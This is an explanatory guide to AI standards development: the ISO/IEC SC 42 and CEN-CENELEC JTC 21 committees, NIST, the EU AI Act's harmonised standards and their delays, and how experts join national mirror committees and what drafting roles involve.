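# Working as a technical expert in AI standards development

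## What AI standards are and which bodies write them

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements, guidance or definitions for common use. A recognised body approves it after the interested parties reach consensus. Standards cover things as varied as screw threads, bank card sizes and factory quality control. AI standards define terms and cover how an organisation should manage its AI systems, how to test those systems and which properties they must have. Standards are voluntary in principle, but laws, contracts and buyers make many of them conditions of doing business, so the people who draft them have some say over how companies build and check AI.

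Two committees and one government agency produce most of the texts that come up in AI governance. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) writes international standards, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes European ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes guidance that companies often use as if it were a standard.

### Kinds of standard

| Kind | What it settles | AI example | Status |
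|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | What words mean | ISO/IEC 22989, concepts and terminology | In print since 2022 |
| Management system | How an organisation runs and reviews its own work | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | In print since 2023 |
| Process | Which activities a piece of work includes | ISO/IEC 5338, AI system life cycle processes | In print since 2023 |
| Test method | How to measure a property so that two testers get comparable results | prEN 18281, evaluation methods for computer vision | Draft |
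| Product requirement | What the system itself must do or withstand | prEN 18282, cybersecurity specifications for AI systems | Draft |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. Both examples come from the list that Luxembourg's Portail Qualité keeps. Product requirements make up the smallest part of the AI collection. It is easier to agree that a company should have a risk procedure than to agree how much error is acceptable or how much resistance to attack is enough.

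ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary. It defines an AI system, for instance, as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Nobody is certified against the vocabulary, but it influences other documents that borrow its terms. SC 42's 2025 specification on explaining machine learning models, for example, takes its account of an AI system's life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989. If a definition leaves something out, the texts that rely on it tend to leave it out too. ISO usually charges for its standards, but SC 42 supported a request at its April 2023 meeting to make this one free, according to the committee's history (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

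An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, covering matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An outside auditor can then check all this and issue a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. Because each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, two certified companies can release systems that differ greatly in risk.

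Some of these committees' publications contain no requirements. Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. A technical report (TR) is allowed only to describe a subject, and SC 42's 2025 report on the environmental sustainability of AI is a TR. ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society, is a full international standard but contains only guidance.

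### The international committee: SC 42

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, to avoid writing duplicate or conflicting standards, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025). JTC 1 voted to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok, and ISO says the subcommittee was created in 2017. It first met in Beijing in April 2018 and resolved there to add societal concerns to its programme. Wael William Diab, of the United States, has chaired SC 42 from the start, and his term runs to the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private non-profit body that represents the United States in ISO, provides the secretariat.

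SC 42 had 52 national bodies in December 2022, according to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022). By September 2025 it had 75: 49 full participants and 26 observers. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) also lists more than 800 individual experts, 40 published documents and 61 projects in progress.

Five working groups do SC 42's own drafting:

- WG 1, foundational standards, the home of ISO/IEC 42001 (convenor from Ireland)
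- WG 2, data (United States)
- WG 3, trustworthiness (Ireland)
- WG 4, use cases and applications (Japan)
- WG 5, computational approaches (China)

SC 42 shares six joint working groups with other committees, covering testing, health, functional safety, natural language processing, conformity assessment and finance. New projects in its 2025 plan include AI incident reporting and the risks of generative AI. WG 5 put a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI is AI that matches people across most tasks) in the plan's column for five or more years ahead.

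### The European committee: JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. They announced their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (March 2021), though the European Commission's *General FAQ* dates its establishment to June of that year. Danish Standards, the Danish national body, runs the secretariat. JTC 21 reports to a technical board, and its five working groups cover strategy, operational aspects, engineering aspects, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity.

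Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the standards community has seen. He writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that it draws hundreds of experts from 35 countries. They come because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, relies on standards to fill in technical detail.

JTC 21's first standard in support of that law, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which sets duties for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that firms use in hiring. Portail Qualité still lists the companion standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as drafts.

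### NIST and the other bodies

NIST is an agency with its own staff, and countries don't vote on what it publishes. Its researchers had worked on AI for decades, but its present role in AI standards began in February 2019, when the president ordered it to plan the federal government's part in developing them. Congress later directed it to write the AI Risk Management Framework, which came out in January 2023 and groups an organisation's work on AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. A companion profile for generative AI followed in July 2024. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, which tests advanced models. ANSI holds the American seat in ISO, so a NIST employee who wants to work on an SC 42 text goes through ANSI's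 channels like any other American expert.

Three more bodies come up often, and all have liaison status with SC 42, so they can contribute but not vote. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes standards on the ethical design and transparency of autonomous systems. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), the third standards body that EU law recognises, alongside CEN and CENELEC, concentrates on the security of AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, issues recommendations, some of which cover the use of machine learning in telecoms networks.

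### How the international, European and national levels connect

The members of ISO are countries, not companies, and each country has one national body, such as BSI in Britain or AFNOR in France. The national body runs a mirror committee, which follows the work of an international or European committee, settles the country's position and nominates experts. Germany's mirror committee for JTC 21 is a joint working committee on AI run by DIN, the German national body, and DKE, its electrotechnical counterpart. The slide deck *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (Hallensleben, 2025) shows this committee on the third tier, below SC 42 at the top and JTC 21 in the middle. An engineer in Berlin can therefore reach all three levels by joining the German committee.

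Countries can choose whether to adopt a finished ISO standard, but members of CEN and CENELEC must publish each European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. Estonia's national body, for example, issues EN 18286 as EVS-EN 18286.

International texts can also become European standards, under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC. CEN and CENELEC sometimes adopt a text unchanged, as they did with the AI vocabulary, which became EN ISO/IEC 22989 in 2023. The European and international bodies also develop some texts together. In its 2025 plan, SC 42 expected to hold joint ballots with JTC 21 on a series about functional safety, the discipline of keeping machinery from causing injury when something fails.

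In other cases JTC 21 writes its own standards. The European Commission requested a new standard for quality management, which became EN 18286, even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed and companies were already buying certificates for it. The Commission had concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. SC 42's leadership listed how the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements were working among its challenges for 2024, and a year later could report only cooperation on individual projects and continued discussions. An expert who wins a point in SC 42 may see it carry over into Europe automatically, or may have to win it again with different people.

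### What consensus means

All these committees work by consensus, which ISO/IEC Guide 2 defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but the agreement need not be unanimous.

That definition leaves much to judgement. One expert cannot block a clause by repeating an objection, but a group of manufacturers or several national delegations acting together probably can, because they make up an important part of the interests involved. The convenor, who chairs the working group, decides whether opposition is sustained and whether the issue is substantial. National bodies vote formally later, under separate rules.

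The method tends to produce text that every major interest can accept, rather than the text that the best-informed participant would have written. It is also slow. Smith describes heated disputes inside CEN-CENELEC over working methods, participation rules and governance, and attributes them to a conflict between meeting the AI Act's deadlines and producing technically sound standards with broad support.

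### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Neither ISO nor CEN can compel anyone to follow a standard. The compulsion comes from someone else who points to it.

Legislators and regulators are the most visible of these. On 14 October 2026 the European Commission gave EN 18286 legal effect by publishing a decision in the EU's Official Journal, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. Authorities must now presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may prove compliance another way, but must then make its own case. A 2025 Texas statute takes a looser version of this approach. It offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review, provided that the company substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework.

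Contracts do the same without legislation. A bank that buys an AI tool can require its supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the supplier can require the same of its subcontractors. Further standards support the certificate, including ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It sets the competence that certification bodies need to audit AI management systems, and accreditation bodies use it to check them. In public procurement, a ministry that writes a standard into a tender excludes every bidder that cannot meet it. A small firm with two or three large customers may have little choice about following a voluntary standard if those customers require it.

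### Who the experts are

The standards bodies employ managers and editors, but the people who decide what an AI standard should contain come from industry, academia and civil society groups. Most of them do standards work part-time alongside another job. When Sebastian Hallensleben gave his presentation in May 2025, he was chair of JTC 21 and chief trust officer of the company Resaro, and he listed three other positions. Smith chairs his consortium, has edited SC 42 documents on bias and on the quality of AI systems, and convenes one side of SC 42's joint group on testing.

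SC 42's core of active experts is small compared with its membership. In October 2020 it reappointed nine people as editors of eleven projects. Its twice-yearly plenary meetings now draw about 250 of its 800 or more experts, half of them by video link. The workload has grown faster than the time people can spare. The 2025 business plan lists "call fatigue" and overlapping meetings as problems, and reports a survey of national bodies to find out which problems are most serious.

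## How the EU AI Act created demand for standards experts

In Europe, much of the pressure on experts' time comes from the AI Act. JTC 21 has been working on standards to support the Act since 2023, and most are still in draft.

### From a legal requirement to a cited standard

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first group covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The second covers safety components in products regulated by the older EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, if the product needs third-party assessment.

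Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for both groups on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are too general for an engineer to build to. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure for a tool that ranks job applicants and no method for measuring its accuracy.

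The EU took this design from its product safety rules, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, and departed from the pattern of earlier digital laws such as the GDPR, its data protection regulation. Article 40 of the Act connects the legal requirements to the standards in five steps:

1. The Commission adopts a standardisation request, a formal decision that names the subjects and sets a deadline. CEN and CENELEC can decline it.
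2. JTC 21 drafts the standards, and national bodies comment and vote on them.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the request and the Act.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. People in the field call this citing the standard.
5. Systems that follow the standard then gain the legal benefit that EN 18286 already carries, known as a presumption of conformity.

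Drafters have to satisfy the Commission as well as their own committee, because the Commission can decline to cite a standard that every national body has approved. Each standard has to state which requirements it covers and how fully, and the presumption of conformity applies only to that extent. A provider that follows a standard on logging, for example, gains no presumption that it meets the human oversight requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also requires standards to include, where possible, test methods and criteria that an outsider can verify.

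Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies turn down its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. It may do so only if no standard on the matter has been cited in the Official Journal and none is expected to be within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, and a provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution meets the requirements at least as well.

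The standards bodies have been past their deadline since September 2025. Yet the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, still listed common specifications among the delayed items. Writing these specifications would take much the same expertise as writing standards, which may be one reason the Commission has kept pressing JTC 21 to finish.

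### What the Commission asked for

The Commission made its first request, known to standards bodies as M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. In June 2025 the Commission replaced it with a new decision, which CEN and CENELEC treat as an amendment and number M/613. The new decision kept the ten subjects and aligned the detailed requirements with the final Act.

Portail Qualité's July 2026 data sheet, *AI Act and Standardization*, lists JTC 21's main drafts. "Enquiry" is the stage at which national bodies put a draft out for comment and cast a first vote on it. The drafts' titles match the ten subjects as follows.

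| Subject of the request | Standard meant to answer it | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; German public enquiry ended 11 November |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Draft, July 2026 |
| Record-keeping | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, July 2026 |
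| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 for computer vision; ISO/IEC 23282 for language | Drafts, July 2026 |
| Robustness | None by that name | None |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In print since July 2026; citation on 14 October |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft, July 2026 |

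Robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are faulty or unusual, is the only one of these subjects missing from the titles of the JTC 21 drafts on the list. A standard on another subject may still cover it, and SC 42 has already published a series on the robustness of neural networks.

The drafts depend on one another. The risk management draft, excerpted in iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*, makes some of the content of prEN 18229-1 part of its own requirements. It cites prEN 18229-1 under a title that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, but JTC 21 now splits that material into three parts. A change or delay in one draft affects the others, so an expert who works on one has reason to follow several.

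The same draft is 71 pages long but sets no acceptable level of risk. Providers must set their own objective criteria for what is acceptable. The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights but not risks to the organisation itself, a boundary that JTC 21's experts have disputed.

Under the Commission's request, JTC 21 should not base a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC text unless the text is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet this condition for quality management. When an international text is incompatible, European experts have to draft more original material, which increases the demand for them.

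All ten subjects in the request concern high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can rely on codes of practice, but the European Parliament and Council note that these codes give no presumption of conformity. An expert mainly worried about the most capable models will find little in the request that deals with them directly.

### Missed deadlines and the measures of October 2025

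CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that their work on the standards was significantly behind. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the two bodies expected it to extend into 2026. On 23 June 2025 the Commission nevertheless adopted a replacement request with a deadline of 31 August 2025. It also gave them two months to update their work programme, so the updated programme was due at almost the same time as the standards.

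No standard supporting the Act was finished by the deadline. The risk management draft was due to go to enquiry by 12 February 2025, according to its catalogue entry, but went on 7 May 2026, nearly fifteen months late. The logging draft, which had the same target date, went out three weeks later, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

Smith attributes part of the delay to the size and diversity of JTC 21. He also points out that the Commission wanted standards in areas where no state of the art exists. Standards writers usually set down what good practitioners already do, but here they had to work out much of the practice first. Smith adds that harmonised standards have been late before.

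According to slides published by the Council of the EU, strong interest in JTC 21 brought in many experts who had never drafted standards. Their inexperience probably also slowed the work at first, since they had to learn the committee's rules and drafting conventions while the deadline approached.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded with two decisions in autumn 2025. On 30 September they postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, though they accepted that the market wanted some of them. The pause lasts until the enquiries on the requested standards end and the working groups have dealt with the comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The confederation (ETUC) takes part in JTC 21 without a vote.

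The boards went further at a meeting on 14–16 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft wins a positive vote at enquiry, the two bodies can publish it without the usual second ballot, the Formal Vote, and leave remaining comments for the next version. The boards also provided for small groups of experts already active in the committee to finish drafting the most delayed texts.

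Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports opposition from several key participants. CEN and CENELEC replied that the departure from normal practice was exceptional and was meant to get the standards out on time.

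The objectors had a reasonable case. The Formal Vote gives countries a last chance to reject a text, and deferring a comment to the second edition doesn't help people affected by systems that companies build using the first. Small groups also favour experts who can attend constantly, usually because an employer pays for their time. But the ordinary procedure had already missed its deadline, and companies faced legal requirements with no agreed way to meet them.

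In the end, CEN-CENELEC did not use the shortcut for EN 18286. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment alongside the voting countries, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission cited it three months later.

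Complaints about the process have reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman, a group writing a report on AI standardisation questioned the Commission in December 2024 and met its officials in January 2025. The group wanted to know which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts in JTC 21 are. The Ombudsman ended the case by asking the Commission for more openness, and announced the request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

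### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The delay in the standards eventually led the EU to change the law. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July, the Parliament and Council adopted an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force less than a week before the August deadline. The requirements will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

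The legislators gave late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as main reasons for the postponement. They argued that without standards, compliance was costing companies more than expected. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are delayed further. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* told Danish companies that work on the standards was continuing despite the postponement.

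As of December 2026, EN 18286 is the only requested standard that JTC 21 has finished and the Commission has cited. Of the other drafts with a recent date available, the one on risk management is furthest along. Germany's public enquiry on it closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The enquiry on the cybersecurity draft closed in July, based on the dates in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

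The catalogue gives forecast publication dates of 30 March 2027 for the risk management standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. If the Commission takes three months to cite each of them, as it did with EN 18286, the citations will come around the end of June and the end of August. Companies with Annex III systems would then have three to five months to apply the cited texts before the law's requirements apply to them. They can work from the drafts until then, but the wording may change.

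The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, before either of those forecast dates, so the Commission would have to extend or renew it for the committee to finish under a valid request.

### How strong is the demand for drafters?

JTC 21 clearly attracted a lot of people, many of them new to standards. According to a Portail Qualité data sheet, Luxembourg, a country of fewer than 700,000 people, has 28 delegates on the national commission that follows both JTC 21 and SC 42, and is inviting more people to join. That figure and JTC 21's overall size show that interest is high, but not how membership has changed from year to year.

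The Act was not the only cause of the growth in demand. SC 42, whose standards have no special standing under EU law, has also grown quickly since 2022. Some of that growth may come from companies that sell into Europe and want international standards to match European ones. But AI also became far more prominent in those years, and interest in AI standards would surely have risen without the Act. The Act's effect is easier to see in the work it created, which covered ten subjects, had a deadline, and came with a rule against adopting unsuitable international texts.

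The standards bodies turned away projects that the market wanted so that experts could concentrate on the Commission's request, and they gave the most delayed drafts to small groups of people already active. These decisions are the best evidence of a shortage, because a committee with enough experienced drafters would have had little need for either. JTC 21 seems to have had plenty of members but too few who could turn a disputed requirement into clear, testable text on short notice.

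Recruiting standards experts is hard. In slides that CEN-CENELEC (2026) published from a January meeting of committee officers, ETUC complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part and that it is difficult to motivate people to join. It added that votes go through the national bodies and that it does not have 34 experts, one for each member country. ETUC is arguing for its own position, but a union federation with a small staff can't place people in as many national committees as a large company with offices across Europe.

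The need for drafters has mostly produced unpaid seats at CEN-CENELEC rather than job vacancies. National bodies nominate experts to JTC 21 but normally don't pay them a salary. Employers cover most of the experts' time, and public money covers some of the rest. Some of that money comes through StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports European experts in standards work. Its *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, names Christian Grafenauer of Germany as convenor for EN 18286 and as one of the programme's fellows.

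### Demand for compliance staff

Paid work comes mainly from the companies that have to follow the standards, and the risk management draft gives an idea of the work involved. A provider must write a policy on acceptable risk, keep a risk management file, plan and report tests, check whether its controls work, and collect information after the product is on the market. A separate clause covers the competence of the staff involved. This could easily be a full-time job at a company with several high-risk systems, while a small company may use a consultant.

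Smith explains that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole Act, so a company's quality manager now needs to understand AI law as well as audits and corrective action. Professional AI ethicists may also benefit from the demand for expertise, and JTC 21 has written a standard, EN 18274, published in 2026, that sets competence requirements for them.

But the Omnibus weakened the immediate case for hiring by letting some companies put off recruiting or do without it. Companies have an extra year or more before the high-risk requirements apply. All small and medium-sized firms may now set up a simplified quality management system, which only the smallest could do before. The legislators also confirmed that companies can keep selling further units of a model that was on the market before the new dates without new obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

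Drafters and compliance staff are also in demand at different times. JTC 21 has needed drafters most since 2023, and will until the first standards are finished. Companies will need compliance staff most in the run-up to December 2027 and August 2028, and will still need them afterwards to keep the systems going. Counts of job advertisements over those years would be a better test of paid demand than statements from standards bodies and consultants, who have an interest in calling it strong. Until such counts show a rise, growth in compliance jobs is only a likely result of the law, and engineers have reason to be wary of any figure for it.

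### What remains after the first standards

Drafting will continue after the ten subjects have their standards. If CEN and CENELEC use the October 2025 shortcut, they will have to use second editions to deal with the comments they set aside. New projects that the boards postponed in September 2025 can come back once the enquiries are over. JTC 21 had 35 documents in development in July 2026, and the requested standards accounted for about a third of them. The documents include reports on fundamental rights impact assessment and on managing risk in critical digital infrastructure.

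The Omnibus also creates new work. The legislators want the Commission to request, without undue delay, further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. A maker of medical devices, for example, now faces two sets of rules on risk management and documentation, and a combined standard could spare it some duplicate testing and paperwork. For machinery, the Omnibus instead moved most of the AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, where new rules must apply by August 2028. Those rules will need standards too.

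The first set of standards needed experts who could write general requirements for any high-risk system, but this later work will need people who know both AI and how a surgical robot or an industrial press fails. Fewer people have both kinds of knowledge. A newcomer who joins a national committee at the end of 2026 will probably arrive too late to shape the main structure of the risk management or cybersecurity standards, but can still comment on some of the other drafts. They will have much more time to become useful before the second editions and the product-specific standards.

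## How an expert joins a committee and what the roles involve

Someone who wants to help draft an AI standard can join the mirror committee of their national body, which can then nominate them to an international or European working group. They can also take part through a liaison organisation, such as ETUC. SC 42 and JTC 21 don't take applications from individuals.

### From application to first meeting

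Suppose an engineer in Leeds tests fraud detection models for a bank and wants to work on standards for AI accuracy. Her national body is BSI, which stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Britain left the EU. She needs its committee ART/1, which follows both SC 42 and JTC 21. BSI's *ART/1* shows 110 standards in progress. Nobody can follow that many closely, so she should pick two or three before she applies.

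An expert applies by filling in an online form and attaching a CV. She can apply as an individual or on behalf of an organisation, according to BSI's *How you can help create the standards that make society better*. Some trade associations also look for volunteers. For example, techUK (2022), which represents British technology companies, listed ART/1 among the committees it wanted more of its members to join.

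Backing from such a body doesn't guarantee a place. BSI's committee manager considers what the applicant knows and which interests the committee already represents, and BSI makes the final decision. The engineer may have a better chance than an AI consultant if the committee is short of people who use AI systems rather than advise on them. BSI's 2021 *Committee Recruitment Policy* sets a target of four weeks from application to approval.

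Once an expert joins a committee, she reads drafts and comments on them, mostly by email and on BSI's online platform. She should check which kind of membership she has, because observers and people who only receive papers have no right to comment under BSI's *Standards-Makers Policy* (2023). Committees with active projects meet three or four times a year, according to BSI's *Committee Member Role Description* (2023). Members have no fixed term and can leave at any time, but BSI expects them not to miss three meetings in a row without sending apologies or written comments.

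Commenting also lets the rest of the committee see her work before anyone has to nominate her. If the committee then puts her forward as a UK expert, she joins a working group, where the drafting happens. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), which set the rules for SC 42's groups, allow only people registered in the ISO or IEC directory of experts to take part. However, a convenor can invite an unregistered guest to at most two meetings, which is a useful way to try the work out. A committee may also limit how many experts each country sends.

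When a committee sets up a new working group, national bodies have six weeks to name experts, and the convenor must arrange a first meeting within 12 weeks. The engineer is more likely to join an existing group halfway through a draft. Her first meeting may consist of going through other countries' comments one at a time, so she needs to read the draft and the comments beforehand.

BSI's target covers only the first step. If ART/1 waits for its next quarterly meeting to nominate an expert, she could join a working group one to four months after applying.

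Since 5 October 2026, SC 42 has worked under a single set of procedures for ISO and IEC, which requires every project to belong to a working group. This should make it easier for experts to find the right group. Committees have until April 2027 to assign existing projects, and ISO (2026) warns that it will cancel any that remain unassigned.

### How entry differs in Germany, France and the United States

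Germany's joint DIN/DKE committee dates from January 2018 and had more than 100 experts by November 2022, according to DIN (2023). An engineer with a narrow specialism doesn't have to follow the whole programme, because the committee has subgroups, including one on AI quality and test methods that began work in March 2022. DIN's *Informationstechnik* lists another subgroup, on basic standards and conformity, as responsible for the proposed European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, a project that began in September 2025.

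German civil society groups have an easier route that doesn't require joining the main committee. DIN's consumer council invited people to join an AI expert circle that follows European work and prepares comments. DIN says the comments enter the process through the council or through ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation. Members of the circle therefore depend on the council or ANEC to argue for their comments. Civic Coding (2024), a German network for AI in the public interest, discusses the circle in a guide to quick and accessible ways into standards work.

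In France, newcomers join one of AFNOR's standardisation committees. AFNOR tells them that they don't need to know how standards work and offers them free training in the basics. According to CFONB's *Vade mecum aux experts* (2010), a guide circulated by the French banking standards body, the office running the work must record both the organisation an expert belongs to and whose interests the expert represents. An engineer sent by a consultancy on behalf of a client would therefore have to declare both the consultancy and the client.

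The American route goes through INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, which ANSI accredits. INCITS's *AI* states that the INCITS AI committee is the US technical advisory group to SC 42. This group does the job of a mirror committee. ANSI is not a member of CEN or CENELEC, so this route doesn't lead to JTC 21.

Membership is open to organisations based in the United States, US branches of foreign companies, government bodies, and US citizens or permanent residents, provided the standards affect them directly. Self-employed and self-financed people count as organisations, so an independent researcher can hold a vote.

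INCITS (2021) lets a prospective member attend one meeting before applying. To gain a vote, the member must then sign an agreement, pay the fee and attend one of the next two meetings. Each organisation has one vote, however many people it sends. INCITS sends a written warning to an organisation that misses two of three successive meetings. If the organisation also misses the next one, it becomes an advisory member, which can take part but not vote. The same rule applies to unreturned ballots.

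INCITS consulted on revisions to these procedures until January 2026, so newcomers should check the details. But the eligibility rule appears unchanged, because INCITS's *DPP Membership*, for a newer group on digital product passports, gives much the same list.

Americans can help draft standards as experts in SC 42's working groups without representing a voting member. Representatives of advisory members can serve, and someone from outside the committee can do so for a single period of up to six months. Editors, however, must represent a voting member for as long as they hold the post.

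BSI chooses among applicants based on their knowledge and the balance of the committee. INCITS admits almost anyone who is based in the US, has a direct interest and pays the fee, but it withdraws votes from members who stop attending. A researcher with an unusual background may find INCITS easier to join, but harder to stay in without an employer who will give them time for every meeting and ballot.

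### Joining through a liaison organisation

ISO and IEC recognise three kinds of outside liaison:

- Category A organisations contribute to a committee's work as a whole. They receive its documents, attend its meetings and can nominate experts to its working groups.
- Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that want to stay informed. They receive documents.
- Category C organisations make a technical contribution to one working group.

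Category C is probably the realistic choice for a small research organisation. The organisation must accept the rules on copyright and patents, be willing to contribute technical work, and be sufficiently representative of its field. A new AI safety institute with a dozen staff and no members could find the last condition difficult to meet.

An organisation that applies talks to the committee's officers and sends a form to the ISO or IEC head office, which consults the national body in the organisation's country. If that body objects, ISO's or IEC's technical management board decides. Otherwise the application goes to the committee's full members, and two-thirds of those voting must approve it. If all 49 full members of SC 42 voted, 33 would have to approve. ISO and IEC tell committees to involve all parties at the start of a project, which is a good reason to apply early.

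Liaison status gives no vote, either in the committee or in the national ballots on a draft. But in the working group, an expert from a liaison organisation can argue for a change just as a national expert can, and can even become the convenor. The committee reviews its liaisons at least every two years and can end them.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC make their own liaison arrangements, which also allow comments but not votes.

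The liaison route best suits an organisation that works across borders and has a position to put forward. An individual usually gets more from joining a national committee, where they can help decide how their country votes as well as what the draft says.

### Experts and delegates

Under the ISO and IEC rules, working group experts nominated by national bodies or category A organisations speak for themselves. Category C representatives in the group speak officially for the organisation that sent them. A delegate presents the national committee's agreed position at a meeting of the full committee.

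An American engineer might want a standard to require testing by an outside laboratory, while the US committee opposes it. She can argue for the requirement in the working group and submit a paper marked "Individual Expert Contribution". INCITS doesn't require the US committee to review such papers. But if she attends SC 42's plenary as a US delegate, she has to support the US position. INCITS also requires delegates to attend the delegation's private meetings, unless the head of delegation excuses them.

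British delegates serve for one meeting at a time, so the delegation can change completely from one plenary to the next. UK experts serve longer, usually until the working group finishes its task.

Experts may disagree with their national body, but it is often unwise to do so without warning. ISO/IEC recommend that experts keep their national body informed about the opinions in the working group. The national body votes on the text later, and may vote against it if nobody there understands why a clause its own expert secured is there.

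Under the rule on personal capacity, experts don't take national instructions, but their employers can still influence them. An engineer whose company pays for her time may hesitate to propose a test that its product would fail. The French declaration of interests at least discloses such ties.

### The main roles

The table follows the ISO and IEC rules, with British and American practice for delegations.

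| Role | Who appoints the person | Whose position they present | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | National body or liaison organisation | Their own, except in category C | Until the project or group ends |
| Editor | Committee | The group's agreed text | The project |
| Convenor | Committee | None; must set national position aside | Up to three years, renewable without limit |
| Committee secretary | National body that runs the secretariat | None; must set national position aside | Set by the employer |
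| Subcommittee chair | Parent committee | None; must set national position aside | Up to six years, nine at most |
| Delegate | National committee | The country's | One meeting |
| Head of delegation | Chair of the national committee (US) | The country's | One meeting, plus preparation and a report |

An expert reads the draft, proposes wording and comments on other people's proposals. This is the lightest of the drafting roles, but convenors report inactive national experts, and head office removes them if their national body gives no satisfactory explanation. Their country can't reappoint them to the same group for a year.

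The editor keeps the current draft, suggests answers to comments and makes the changes the group agrees on. Under the new rules, a project has a leader and can have a separate project editor, who checks that the text follows the drafting rules. ISO suggests appointing an editor for complex projects so that the leader can concentrate on the technical content. If nobody takes the post, the leader does both jobs. Project editor could be a sensible first post for an expert who writes well but is new to committee politics.

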